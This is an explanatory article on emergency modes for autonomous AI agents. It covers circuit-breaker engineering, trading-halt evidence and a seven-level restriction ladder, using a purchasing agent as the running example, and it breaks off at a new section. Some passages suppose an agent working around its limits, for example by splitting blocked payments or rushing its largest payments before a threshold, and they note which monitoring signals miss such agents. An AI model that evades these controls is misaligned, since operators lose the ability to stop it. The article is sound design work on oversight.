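# Emergency modes for autonomous AI agents: graduated restriction from slowing down to lockdown

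## What an emergency mode is, and how electrical and software circuit breakers work

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions with tools, accounts and files. An emergency mode is a state that the agent's operator prepares in advance, in which the agent is allowed to do less than usual or nothing at all. The idea comes from the circuit breaker, which electrical engineers have used for about a century and which stock exchanges and programmers later adapted to their own kinds of failure.

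Suppose a company runs a purchasing agent that can read invoices, email suppliers and make payments from the company's account, and it starts paying invoices from a supplier that nobody in the office recognises. Switching the agent off would stop those payments, but it would also leave genuine suppliers unpaid and interrupt a half-finished exchange about a late delivery. The operator could instead cap the agent at five payments an hour, hold every payment until a person approves it, remove its power to pay but let it keep reading and emailing, or pause it with its work saved. The full range of restrictions runs from throttling, which only slows an agent, to lockdown, in which the operator also cuts its connections and revokes its credentials.

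Each of these counts as an emergency mode only if someone has defined it, built a way to impose it and decided what triggers it in advance. An operator who has to work out during an incident which credential lets the agent make payments will probably impose the most drastic restriction available.

A kill switch ends an agent's activity at once, usually on a person's order. A circuit breaker restricts or stops activity automatically when a measured signal passes a set limit. A person with a kill switch can act on any evidence they find convincing, such as a phone call from a puzzled supplier, but a circuit breaker responds only to the signal its designer chose to measure. For example, if the purchasing agent's breaker counts payments per hour, it will trip on forty payments of €40 but not on a single payment of €400,000 to a fraudster.

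A person might catch the single payment if they were watching and acted quickly enough. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on halting AI agents, describes a scenario in which an agent sells off its principal's investments faster than the principal can read the confirmations, and undoing the trades is slow, costly and incomplete. This difference in speed is the basic argument for having an automatic control as well as a manual one.

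Some vocabulary carries over from electrical engineering. To trip a system is to move it into an emergency mode. A false trip has no real fault behind it, and a missed trip is a fault that triggered nothing. A reset is the procedure that lifts the mode. (The name "circuit breakers" also belongs to an unrelated technique for training AI models to refuse harmful requests.)

### Inside an electrical breaker

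A household circuit breaker protects wiring from currents high enough to overheat it. The type in most European homes has two mechanisms in one housing, because a circuit can go wrong in two different ways.

A moderate overload, such as too many heaters on one circuit, warms the wires over minutes. Inside the breaker, the current flows through a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as it heats. When it has bent far enough, it releases a latch, and a spring pulls the contacts apart. Because heating takes time, a small overload can last a while before the breaker trips, and a brief surge doesn't trip it. In a short circuit, the current jumps to many times its normal value, and a delay of minutes could start a fire. The breaker therefore also has a coil that carries the same current. The coil's magnetic pull grows with the current, and above a certain level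 it releases the latch immediately.

The current at which a breaker should trip instantly depends on what is plugged in. The *Guide to Low Voltage Circuit-Breaker Standards* (2022), from the British electrical trade association BEAMA, lists three standard types, each of which trips within a tenth of a second at some current within its range. Type B trips at 3 to 5 times the rated current and suits heaters and cookers; type C trips at 5 to 10 times and suits motors; type D trips at 10 to 20 times and suits transformers. A 32-amp type B breaker therefore trips instantly somewhere between 96 and 160 amps. Motors and transformers briefly draw a large current when they start, so a type B breaker on a big motor could trip every morning with nothing wrong. Similarly, a payment limit tuned during a quiet week would trip needlessly on an agent that pays most of its invoices on the last day of the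 month.

Two smaller features are also worth copying. Most breakers will trip even while someone holds the lever in the "on" position, so nobody can override the protection that way. The standard also includes a test for resetting a breaker while the fault is still present. In the version BEAMA describes, the breaker opens on a fault, stays open for three minutes, then closes onto the same fault and has to open again.

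### The inverse-time formula

On larger networks a separate device, the protection relay, measures the current and signals the breaker to open. The relay's delay follows a curve, and the most common one is the "standard inverse" curve of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC):

t = TMS × 0.14 / ((I/Is)^0.02 − 1)

Here t is the time to trip in seconds and I is the measured current. The relay starts timing when I exceeds the set current, Is. TMS, the time multiplier setting, scales the trip time at every current.

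With TMS = 1 and a current of twice the set value, the denominator is 2^0.02 − 1 = 0.01396, so the delay is 0.14 / 0.01396 = 10.03 seconds. At ten times the set value, the denominator is 10^0.02 − 1 = 0.04713, and the delay is 2.97 seconds. When the current exactly equals the set value, the denominator is zero and the delay is infinite, so the relay never trips, which is correct for a line that is only carrying a heavy load. With TMS = 0.1, the first two delays fall to about 1 second and 0.3 seconds.

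On the standard curve, a fivefold increase in current cuts the delay by a factor of only about 3.4. Schneider Electric's *Overcurrent Protection for Phase and Earthfaults*, a chapter of the equipment maker's engineering guide, also gives a "very inverse" curve, t = TMS × 13.5 / ((I/Is) − 1), and an "extremely inverse" one, t = TMS × 80 / ((I/Is)² − 1). With TMS = 1, they give the following delays.

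| Current, as a multiple of the set current | Standard inverse | Very inverse | Extremely inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.0 s | 13.5 s | 26.7 s |
| 5 | 4.3 s | 3.4 s | 3.3 s |
| 10 | 3.0 s | 1.5 s | 0.8 s |
| 20 | 2.3 s | 0.7 s | 0.2 s |

The steepest curve allows the most time for small excesses and the least for large ones. Schneider Electric recommends it for lines that feed refrigerators and water heaters, which stay connected through a power cut and all draw current at once when the supply returns. An agent that resumes after a pause with a backlog of unpaid invoices would cause a similar spike on a payments counter.

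Someone designing limits for agents can use the formula to make the time allowed above a limit depend on the size of the excess. With a single threshold, the designer has to choose between tripping on every busy hour and missing a slow problem. Under an inverse-time rule, the purchasing agent could run at twice its normal payment rate for ten minutes before being restricted, but at ten times its normal rate for only a few seconds.

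### Selectivity

Selectivity means stopping the smallest part that contains the fault and leaving the rest running. Current usually reaches a socket through at least two breakers in series, a main one near the supply and a smaller one for the circuit, so a short circuit at the socket sends the same fault current through both. Engineers want the breaker on the load side to open and the one on the supply side to stay closed, which is how the equipment maker ABB describes selectivity, following the IEC's definition. The rest of the building then keeps its power.

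The simplest way to make only the breaker nearest a fault open is to give each relay a different delay. Schneider Electric gives an example with four relays along one line, set to 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 seconds, with the shortest delay farthest from the source. A fault at the far end starts all four timers. After 0.6 seconds the breaker nearest the fault opens and the current stops, so the other three timers never run out. The 0.4-second gap between neighbours has to cover the time a breaker needs to interrupt the current, errors in the relays' timing, and the brief time a relay may keep running after the current stops. For modern digital relays, Schneider Electric puts the typical gap at 0.3 seconds. If the gap is too small, two breakers open for one fault, some customers lose power unnecessarily, and engineers have trouble locating the fault.

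If relays are coordinated by delay alone, however, a fault right beside the source, which produces the largest current, takes the longest to clear. Relay engineers therefore turned to inverse-time curves, which shorten the delay as the current rises and can still keep the relays tripping in the right order. Schneider Electric plots one relay set at 100 amps with a time multiplier of 1.0 and another set at 125 amps with a time multiplier of 1.3. If the second is nearer the source and 1,000 amps flow through both, the first trips after 2.97 seconds, which stops the current before the second would trip at 4.29 seconds.

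The purchasing agent's operator has a similar problem if twenty other agents use the same payment service. If the limit on the shared service is as tight and as fast as the limit on each agent, a fault in one agent will stop all twenty-one. The shared limit therefore has to be looser or slower, but it is still needed because the limit on an individual agent may fail.

### Reclosing

When a household breaker trips, a person closes it again. On overhead power lines, utilities often automate reclosing because most faults there clear themselves, such as when lightning strikes or a branch touches the line and falls off. *Auto Reclosing*, an introduction to the technique, states that 80 to 90 per cent of faults on these lines are transient.

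ABB's *Distribution Automation Handbook Section 8.14 Automatic Reclosing* describes how a breaker responds to a fault on a power line. The relay trips the breaker, and after a short pause, typically 0.2 to 2 seconds in the fast schemes, the breaker closes again. If the fault has gone, customers notice only a blink of the lights. If the fault persists, the relay trips the breaker again, and the next attempt usually follows a longer pause of 10 to 180 seconds. When the permitted attempts run out, the breaker normally stays open and the reclosing unit locks out. Control-room staff then have to locate the fault and isolate it. If the line stays healthy for a set period after an attempt, the count of attempts resets.

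A modern unit does not try to reclose a breaker that trips right after a person has closed it by hand, for example at the end of maintenance, because a fault that is already there when the line comes back is probably permanent.

Whether retrying is wise also depends on the weather. After the 2009 bushfires in Victoria, Australia, a royal commission concluded that utilities must disable reclosing on days of high fire risk but keep it on low-risk days so that the supply stays reliable. In California, the utility Pacific Gas and Electric set its lines to shut off within a tenth of a second when an object strikes them. According to the *EPSS Fact Sheet* from CPUC, the state's utilities regulator, the company reports significantly fewer wildfire ignitions, but its customers have had more frequent and longer outages, which come without notice and can last for days. Portland General Electric's *Enhanced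 Powerline Safety Settings* describes devices in Oregon that work in three different ways depending on the fire risk.

So when the same branch falls on the same line, the right response can be to retry in March but leave the line dead in August. For an agent, the equivalent would be tighter limits at night, when nobody is there to notice a bad payment, or in a week when the account holds far more money than usual.

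### The software pattern

Programs call other programs across a network, and these calls can hang. If many callers wait on one unresponsive service, they use up their own memory and connections and begin to fail too, so the failure spreads from system to system. Michael Nygard's book *Release It* popularised a remedy called the circuit breaker, and *Circuit Breaker* (Fowler, 2014) implements it in a few dozen lines of code.

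A software circuit breaker wraps a call and counts its failures. Its three states are named after those of an electrical circuit, where current flows only when the circuit is closed. When the breaker is closed, calls go through; when it is open, it rejects them; and when it is half-open, it lets a call through as a trial.

If a purchasing agent's software asks a bank's service for an exchange rate before paying a foreign invoice, and the service has just crashed, the breaker is at first closed, with a failure count of zero. It passes the request on and starts a timer, which in Fowler's example runs for a hundredth of a second. When the time runs out, the breaker adds one to its count and returns an error. Four more calls fail the same way, which brings the count to the threshold of five and opens the breaker. On the sixth call, the breaker returns an error immediately without contacting the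 bank. The purchasing software no longer wastes time waiting, and the bank's service receives less traffic while it recovers.

Once a tenth of a second has passed since the last failure, the breaker becomes half-open and lets the next request through to the bank. If an answer comes back, the failure count resets to zero and the breaker closes. If the request times out, the wait starts over. These values suit a demonstration, and a real system would need its own.

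Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* sets a stricter test for recovery. Its breaker closes only after a set number of consecutive successes, and a single failure in the half-open state opens it again. The breaker also counts failures within a fixed interval, so occasional errors spread over a day do not trip it. Fowler suggests different thresholds for different errors, such as ten timeouts but three failed connections.

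Fowler adds that the calling program needs a plan for when the breaker is open, such as using slightly old data or queuing a card authorisation for later. He also says operations staff should be able to trip and reset the breaker by hand. The same mechanism can then serve as both circuit breaker and kill switch.

Software circuit breakers also have a selectivity problem. If a service spreads its data over several stores and one fails, errors from that store raise the breaker's error count, and the breaker may block calls to the healthy stores. Programmers can give each store its own breaker, though this adds complexity.

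### Where the analogy is weak

The software pattern relies on trouble showing up as an error, but when an agent misbehaves, its calls often succeed. If the purchasing agent sends money to a fraudster and the bank confirms the payment, Fowler's breaker would record a success and reset its failure count to zero. A breaker for agents has to measure something other than failed calls, and it is not obvious what.

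Electrical engineers can measure current directly, and the damage it does to a wire follows from well-understood physics. The harm done by a payment is harder to measure because it depends on who receives the money and why. Designers of agent systems therefore count things that they hope will correlate with harm. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of autonomous agents, would freeze an agent that makes more than 40 tool calls or sends more than 120 messages on one task. In an attempt to monitor the agent's reasoning more directly, the system would also convert each piece of the agent's output into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and freeze the agent when that list is unusually far from those of its recent output.

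This is ingenious, but it can miss an agent that goes wrong gradually, because the baseline shifts with the agent's behavior. It can also miss an agent that had a bad goal from the start, because that agent may never depart from its baseline.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a breaker for agents that administer server clusters. It opens after repeated failed repairs of the same object or repeated refusals by the policy rules. It also opens when a change the agent made does not improve the reading that prompted it. This last signal is more promising because it is based on results, and it works because a server cluster has readings that should improve after a repair. The purchasing agent has no such reading, and the first clear sign of a wrong payment may be a complaint weeks later.

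Automatic reset also works poorly for agents. Reclosing makes sense on power lines because lightning is gone within a fraction of a second. If the purchasing agent misbehaved because of a forged invoice in its inbox, the invoice will still be there after any number of pauses, and one correct payment in a half-open state proves very little. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which proposes breakers for whole markets of interacting agents, would resume full operation only after the anomaly has been classified and, where necessary, contained. This is slower than a timer, but it looks like the better default for agents.

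A breaker can itself fail. Many relays on large networks depend on a battery to trip their breakers, so if the battery is dead, the breaker doesn't trip and the current keeps flowing. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends the opposite for AI systems, where a breaker should disconnect by default if anything compromises the mechanism. Any fault in the breaker, or any attack on it, then stops the agent, which is tolerable for an agent that handles purchasing but less so for one that runs a hospital's oxygen supply.

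The most fundamental difference is that an agent can react to the breaker. Electric current cannot split itself into portions that each stay below the limit, but an agent told to get its suppliers paid might split a large payment that fails, or email a supplier to arrange another route. It could do this without hostile intent, simply by persisting at its task. Some designs already account for this. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a human's approval covers one action with its exact details and then expires, so the agent cannot reuse it for a different action. Stock exchanges have more experience with the problem, because traders know where the limits are and can act before the market reaches them.

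## Trading halts: the rules and their measured effects

Stock exchanges have had automatic stops since 1988, and computer programs now do most of the trading that these rules stop. The stops vary in strength, and because exchanges time-stamp every order, researchers can check what each one did. This order data is the best record anyone has of graduated stops on fast machine activity. The results are mixed, and exchanges have rewritten their rules several times after days when the stops blocked too much trading or too little.

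### From the 1987 crash to the present rule

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6 per cent. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady concluded that the disorder had acted as a crude circuit breaker. It argued that markets should design coordinated halts in advance, because the alternative was "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the US exchanges wrote with advisers from trading and investment firms, describes what happened next.

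The first rule, in 1988, halted trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day (12 per cent at the time) and for two hours if it fell 400 (19 per cent). The index then rose for years, so the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall. The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but when the rule first triggered a halt, on 27 October that year, the Dow was down only 4.54 per cent. Trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. and resumed at 3:06. The index dropped another 200 points, and a second halt at 3:30 closed the market for the day.

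Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, later pointed out that the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. They also found little evidence that the market had been running out of buyers. In other words, this was a false trip. Some of the selling after the first halt may even have come from the rule itself, because the second trigger was close and traders knew it would shut the market until morning. (A company that caps its purchasing agent at €50,000 a day will have the same trouble with fixed amounts once its business has doubled.)

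In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 per cent, which turned out to be too loose. During the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9 per cent between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and rebounded within minutes. Some shares traded for a cent. The circuit breaker did not trip, and even a 10 per cent fall would not have tripped it, because the first threshold did not apply after 2:30.

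At about 2:45 that afternoon, an automatic control did pause trading for five seconds in the main contract at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where traders buy and sell futures contracts tied to stock indices. Prices began to recover around the same time. A single case can't show that the pause caused the recovery, but it suggests that a useful stop can be very short.

### A trading day under the market-wide rule

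The present rule dates from 2012 and uses the S&P 500, a broader index of 500 large companies. In the New York Stock Exchange's version, described in its *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), a fall of 7 per cent (Level 1) or 13 per cent (Level 2) from the previous day's close halts trading for at least 15 minutes. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 per cent (Level 3) ends trading for the day whenever it occurs.

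Suppose the index closes at 6,000 on Monday. Before Tuesday's opening, a data system shared by the exchanges calculates the three trigger values (5,580, 5,220 and 4,800). From 9:30, it checks the index every second.

At 10:10 the index falls to 5,580. The shared system sends a breach message, and each exchange sends a halt message for every stock it lists. Trading in options on those stocks also stops. At 10:25 the exchanges start auctions to reopen trading, matching the buy and sell orders for each stock at a single price. If an electronic auction on one of NYSE's smaller exchanges can't find a price within set limits, the exchange widens the limits and tries again five minutes later. On NYSE's main exchange, a human market maker can set the price.

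By noon the index has recovered to 5,700, and then it falls through 5,580 again. Trading continues because Level 1 has already tripped that day. At 3:24 the index reaches 5,220, which halts trading until 3:39. If it had reached that level a minute later, trading would have continued. A stock that has not reopened by 3:50 stays shut until the closing auction. At 3:52 the index hits 4,800, and all trading stops until Wednesday, when the system calculates new triggers from Tuesday's close.

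Because of that daily recalculation, an index could fall 6 per cent a day for five days, losing about 27 per cent, without triggering a halt. The exchanges can tolerate this because the rule is meant to interrupt a panic, and a decline spread over a week leaves plenty of time to think. An operator who wants to limit an agent's total losses would need a second counter that doesn't reset overnight.

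### Price bands for single stocks

A separate rule, Limit Up-Limit Down, covers individual stocks. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an SEC page for investors, the rule blocks trades outside a band above and below the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price moves to the edge of the band and does not come back within 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses. HowStuffWorks' *What Causes Stock Market Trading to Halt?* says the pause lasts five minutes.

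The rule first blocks only the extreme trades, then pauses trading completely if the pressure persists. For stocks above $3, a table in Sifat and Mohamad's *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (2020) lists a band of 5 per cent either side of the average price for the most important securities and 10 per cent for the rest. A large company's share that has averaged $100 can trade between $95 and $105. In 2015 the bands were twice as wide just after the opening and just before the close, when prices normally jump about, but the exchanges removed some of this doubling in February 2020.

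Because the band follows the price, a share that falls slowly enough never reaches the band's lower limit. A share that loses 1 per cent a minute is only about 2.5 per cent below its five-minute average, so it stays inside a 5 per cent band even though it loses a quarter of its value in half an hour. The AgentCity proposal has the same weakness when it compares an agent with its own recent output. The market-wide rule avoids this by measuring from a price that stays fixed all day, which is a good reason to use both a moving and a fixed reference.

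### 24 August 2015: a thousand pauses and a missed trip

Both rules faced a hard test on the morning of 24 August 2015, after markets fell around the world. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that the main S&P 500 futures contract had dropped by 5 per cent before the opening, the most its exchange allowed. The single-stock rule then produced 1,278 pauses, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* repeats an estimate, cited by an SEC commissioner, that about 85 per cent of the day's halts were in exchange-traded funds.

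These funds hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. Traders keep a fund's price in line by comparing it with the prices of the shares it holds, but many of those shares had no price yet that morning. The New York Stock Exchange opens its stocks partly by hand on volatile days, as a safeguard, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38 per cent of its S&P 500 companies. The missing prices left traders without a basis for comparison, which helped cause fund prices to fall far below the value of their holdings and hit their bands.

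This can't be the whole explanation, because a large fund that tracks Nasdaq companies also swung violently in price, and Nasdaq opens its stocks electronically at 9:30.

The market-wide breaker did not trip. According to the summary of the SEC's study reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the published S&P 500 fell 5.2 per cent, short of the 7 per cent trigger. The company that calculates the index uses prices from each stock's home exchange, so it was still using Friday's closing price for every stock that New York had not opened. The largest fund that tracks the index fell 7.8 per cent, and that fund's holdings fell 8 per cent at live prices, so an up-to-date index would probably have crossed the trigger.

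The designers had chosen a sensible signal and threshold, but the breaker failed to trip because some of the data behind the number it received was three days old. An agent's circuit breaker could fail the same way if it reads a payments log that updates once an hour. Six years later, the Working Group recommended that an independent body calculate the index in parallel, though it meant this as a backup against failures, not as a fix for late openings.

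### The four halts of March 2020

The market-wide rule in its present form first tripped in the early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when it halted trading four times in ten days. The MWCB Working Group gives the time of each halt to the second.

| Date in March 2020 | Index crossed −7% | Reopening auctions began | Index at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
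| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

The halts worked well mechanically. Trading in more than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped promptly each time, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt's end. On 16 March the halt came one second after the market opened, before most stocks in the index had completed their opening auctions.

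The weak points were in the linked markets. About 900,000 options series also had to stop trading, and the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that reached the public record after the halts had begun. The CME did not subscribe to the data feed that carried the halt messages. Its staff listened in on a conference call with the other exchanges and stopped its market by hand, about a minute late each time. Traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts during those delays, and none of those trades were cancelled.

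After the halts, the exchanges also changed the order in which markets reopen. Index futures now reopen ten minutes into a halt, five minutes before stocks, so that stock traders have a price to go by when their auctions begin. The CME widened its overnight limit from 5 to 7 per cent to match the stock market's first trigger.

The Working Group concluded that the halts calmed traders, because prices moved less from second to second after each reopening. But the exchanges were assessing their own rule, and violent price swings tend to subside even without a halt. The World Federation of Exchanges, another industry body, also judged halts favourably in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*.

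*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a stronger method, difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over the same event. It finds that just after reopening, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider, but trading volume rose and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. The halts seem to have brought buyers back but made the first few minutes of trading less stable.

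Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, doubts that the market needed the halts. In an MIT Sloan article, he says there were no obvious signs of dysfunction in the data as the index approached the trigger. Prices were falling because a pandemic had started, and the market was arguably responding as it should. If he is right, the breaker correctly detected a large fall but stopped a market that was working properly, and did so four times.

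### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5 per cent move in an index of 300 large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day. The index triggered the 15-minute halt and then the early close on both 4 and 7 January. The authorities suspended the rule from 8 January.

The thresholds look like a mistake in hindsight. Chinese share prices normally move more than American ones, so a 5 per cent trigger was low. After the short pause, a further fall of only two percentage points would end trading for the day, the same flaw Americans had complained about in 1997. Anyone who still wanted to sell when trading resumed therefore had good reason to do so immediately. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, a study of those two days, finds that the halts failed to steady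 the market, delayed price adjustment and added to volatility and speculation.

### The magnet effect

The magnet effect is the idea that an approaching halt makes people trade faster, which brings the halt closer. If the effect is strong enough, a circuit breaker helps cause the sharp price move it was meant to contain.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how the prospect of a trading halt affects the market beforehand. Investors can't sell their shares during a halt, whatever news arrives, so shares become less attractive as the market nears the trigger, and some investors sell early. Prices have to drop further before anyone will buy those shares. The drop brings the market closer to the trigger, which gives the remaining investors a stronger reason to sell. In the model, volatility rises steeply as the market approaches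 the trigger.

They then tested this on trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market moved closer to the nearest trigger, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely. Volatility also rose faster close to the trigger, as the model predicts. I would expect some of this pattern even without a breaker, though.

 The market only gets that close to a trigger on days of very bad news, when trading is frantic anyway.

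The wider evidence favours a magnet effect but is not conclusive. Sifat and Mohamad list 33 empirical studies, of which 21 find the effect and 12 do not. Most of the 33 studies concern limits on single stocks or futures contracts, because market-wide halts are rare.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the data. In Taiwan, a study of daily closing prices from 1990 to 1996 did not find the effect, while three later studies of intraday prices all did. A rush that lasts ten minutes is easy to miss in a closing price. But studies of Spanish and German stocks also used intraday prices and found no effect.

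The most direct evidence comes from traders' orders. Goldstein and Kavajecz found that traders on the New York Stock Exchange cancelled an unusual number of standing offers to buy on 27 October 1997, in the nine minutes before the index neared its trigger. Brogaard and Roshak found nearly the opposite when they compared the 2,000 largest US stocks before and after single-stock limits were introduced in 2010, using stocks without limits as a control group. Their results suggest that well-informed traders hold back near a limit to avoid triggering it. A study of US Treasury bond futures also found prices moving slightly away from the limit.

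Studies disagree about whether China's market-wide circuit breaker had a magnet effect in January 2016. One difference-in-differences study found none. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of stocks that were rising towards their own price ceilings during the collapse. By one measure, the magnet effect of those ceilings grew six-fold when the index came within 3 per cent of the market-wide trigger. That would mean two safeguards can reinforce each other's side effects.

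The MWCB Working Group rejects the idea of a magnet effect for the US triggers at 7 and 13 per cent. It notes that the index fell 6.07 per cent on 11 March 2020 and turned back before reaching 7 per cent, and that on the four halt days it kept falling after the halt but never reached 13 per cent. This is weak evidence, because the magnet effect concerns how fast prices approach a trigger, and where they settled afterwards shows little about that.

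Trading halts probably do attract prices toward their triggers in some markets, but the effect is weak or absent in others, and a tight trigger makes it more likely. To reduce it, Chen recommends setting the threshold wide relative to normal price swings and looking for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in a theoretical model that a trigger tied to volatility attracts prices less than one tied to a price level. Subrahmanyam, using an older model, suggests giving the regulator some discretion so that traders can't predict exactly when a halt will come.

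### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

All of these rules respond to prices. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a fault in its own software, which no halt rule was designed to catch. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the events of that morning.

Knight had written new code for the program that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function, so orders with that setting were handled correctly on seven servers but triggered the old function on the eighth. The old function had originally stopped sending orders once a customer's request was complete, but a change in 2005 had disconnected the count that made it stop. The server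 therefore kept sending orders, producing 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unintended share purchases and about $3.15 billion of unintended sales. These nearly balanced, so a broad index would have moved little, even though 37 stocks moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of their trading.

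Before the market opened, an internal system sent the firm's staff 97 emails that named the error, but nobody had set these up as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. The main monitoring screen did not display the limits, and it lagged when trading volumes were high.

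Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting the program. Its technicians looked for the fault while the program kept sending orders. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. A crude kill switch used in the first few minutes would have prevented most of the loss. US rules already required brokers to have automatic controls against erroneous orders, and the SEC found that Knight had violated those rules.

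### The EU's kill function

European law now requires the control that Knight lacked. Under Article 12 of the EU's rules for algorithmic trading firms, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every exchange it is connected to. It must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. This lets the firm cancel only a faulty program's orders instead of all its orders.

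A firm's kill functionality can combine switches and written procedures across several systems, according to *Kill functionality* (2017) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's market regulator. The firm doesn't need a single button for everything, but one decision must lead to the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any subset of them. ESMA also mentions gradual procedures, since pulling every order at once could disturb the market.

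*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (European Commission, 2017) requires exchanges to have a kill function as well. They use it when a firm asks for help because it can't delete its own orders, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. The exchange can therefore stop a firm's orders if the firm's own switch fails.

The duty to cancel covers only orders that are still waiting, and nearly all of the damage at Knight came from orders that had already gone through. Cancelling also doesn't stop a faulty program from sending new orders, so the firm has to disconnect it too. For the purchasing agent, the equivalent would be to withdraw its queued payments and revoke its access to the bank, but neither step would recover money already sent.

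### What carries over to AI agents

The practice of rehearsing halts carries over easily to AI agents. The US exchanges test their market-wide halt four times a year. While preparing for a 2019 test of reopening the morning after a Level 3 closure, they found that they planned to reopen in different ways. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020, the same month that four market-wide halts occurred. An operator could find similar gaps by deliberately triggering the agent's circuit breaker at a quiet time.

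AI agents might also show the magnet effect, although they wouldn't fear being stuck with falling shares. If the purchasing agent can see that it will lose its power to pay after two more payments, it may send the two largest first, or combine several invoices into one payment, because its task is to get suppliers paid. Hiding the threshold would make this harder, but would also prevent a well-behaved agent from planning its work around the limit.

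The signal that triggers a halt is much harder to copy, because an AI agent's conduct has no number like a share price, and usually only its operator can see the logs. A share price is public and changes continuously while the market is open, and everyone agrees on what it is. Even with that signal, the exchanges spent decades adjusting their thresholds, and on one morning in 2015 they were partly using the wrong prices.

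A handful of exchanges list nearly all US stocks, and they already share data systems and a conference call, so one message can stop trading in 9,000 securities. Even then, the CME was a minute late. An AI agent may act through a model company, an email provider, a bank and dozens of websites, none of which has agreed to stop when another does. The proposed market-style circuit breakers among AI agents would first need such an agreement. Exchanges also cancelled the few thousand option trades that went through despite a halt in March 2020, but a bank usually can't cancel a payment once a supplier or fraudster has withdrawn the money.

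## The levels of restriction, from throttling to lockdown

A stock exchange can block extreme trades, pause trading or close for the day. The operator of an AI agent has more choices, because they can take away one power and leave the others. The ladder below ranks these choices in seven levels, from mildest to most severe, and applies each to the purchasing agent. The times are rough estimates for a small company that has prepared every level in advance.

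| Level | What the agent can still do | What the company loses | Time to undo | Fault it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Everything, while staff watch more of it | Staff time | None | An odd pattern that may be harmless |
| Throttling | Everything, but at most five payments an hour | Prompt payment on busy days | Seconds | A loop, or a burst of small payments |
| Restricted mode | Read invoices and email suppliers, but not pay | Automatic payments | Minutes | A fault that involves one power |
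| Human approval for each action | Prepare payments and emails, which go out when a person agrees | Speed, and hours of staff time a day | Minutes, plus clearing the queue | Poor judgement in an agent that is usually right |
| Suspension | Nothing, but its work and memory are saved | All new work | Minutes, if the saved memory is sound | A serious fault that nobody can explain yet |
| Full stop | Nothing | Unfinished work and working memory | Minutes to hours | A runaway process or a corrupted memory |
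| Lockdown | Nothing, and its old credentials no longer work | Also the work of anything that shares those credentials | Days or weeks | Stolen credentials, or an agent that works around its limits |

Apple's devices and OpenAI's ChatGPT both have a setting called Lockdown Mode, but on this ladder both would be restricted modes rather than lockdowns, because the system keeps running with fewer features.

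### Slowing an agent down

Closer monitoring takes no power away from the agent, so it is an emergency mode only in a loose sense, but an operator can justify using it on weak evidence. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervision system for agents. At its first level, the agent keeps all its powers while the system records more of its activity and asks a person to check high-risk decisions.

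Throttling delays harm, which leaves more time to respond. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that AI agents write together, notes that an extra contribution takes an agent very little effort, and that a rate limit makes harmful contributions take longer.

A throttle on payments has to limit their size as well as their number. If a purchasing agent can make five payments an hour of up to €2,000 each, a fault that starts at midnight can cost at most €80,000 by eight in the morning. But the throttle delays legitimate payments as much as faulty ones.

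### Taking powers away

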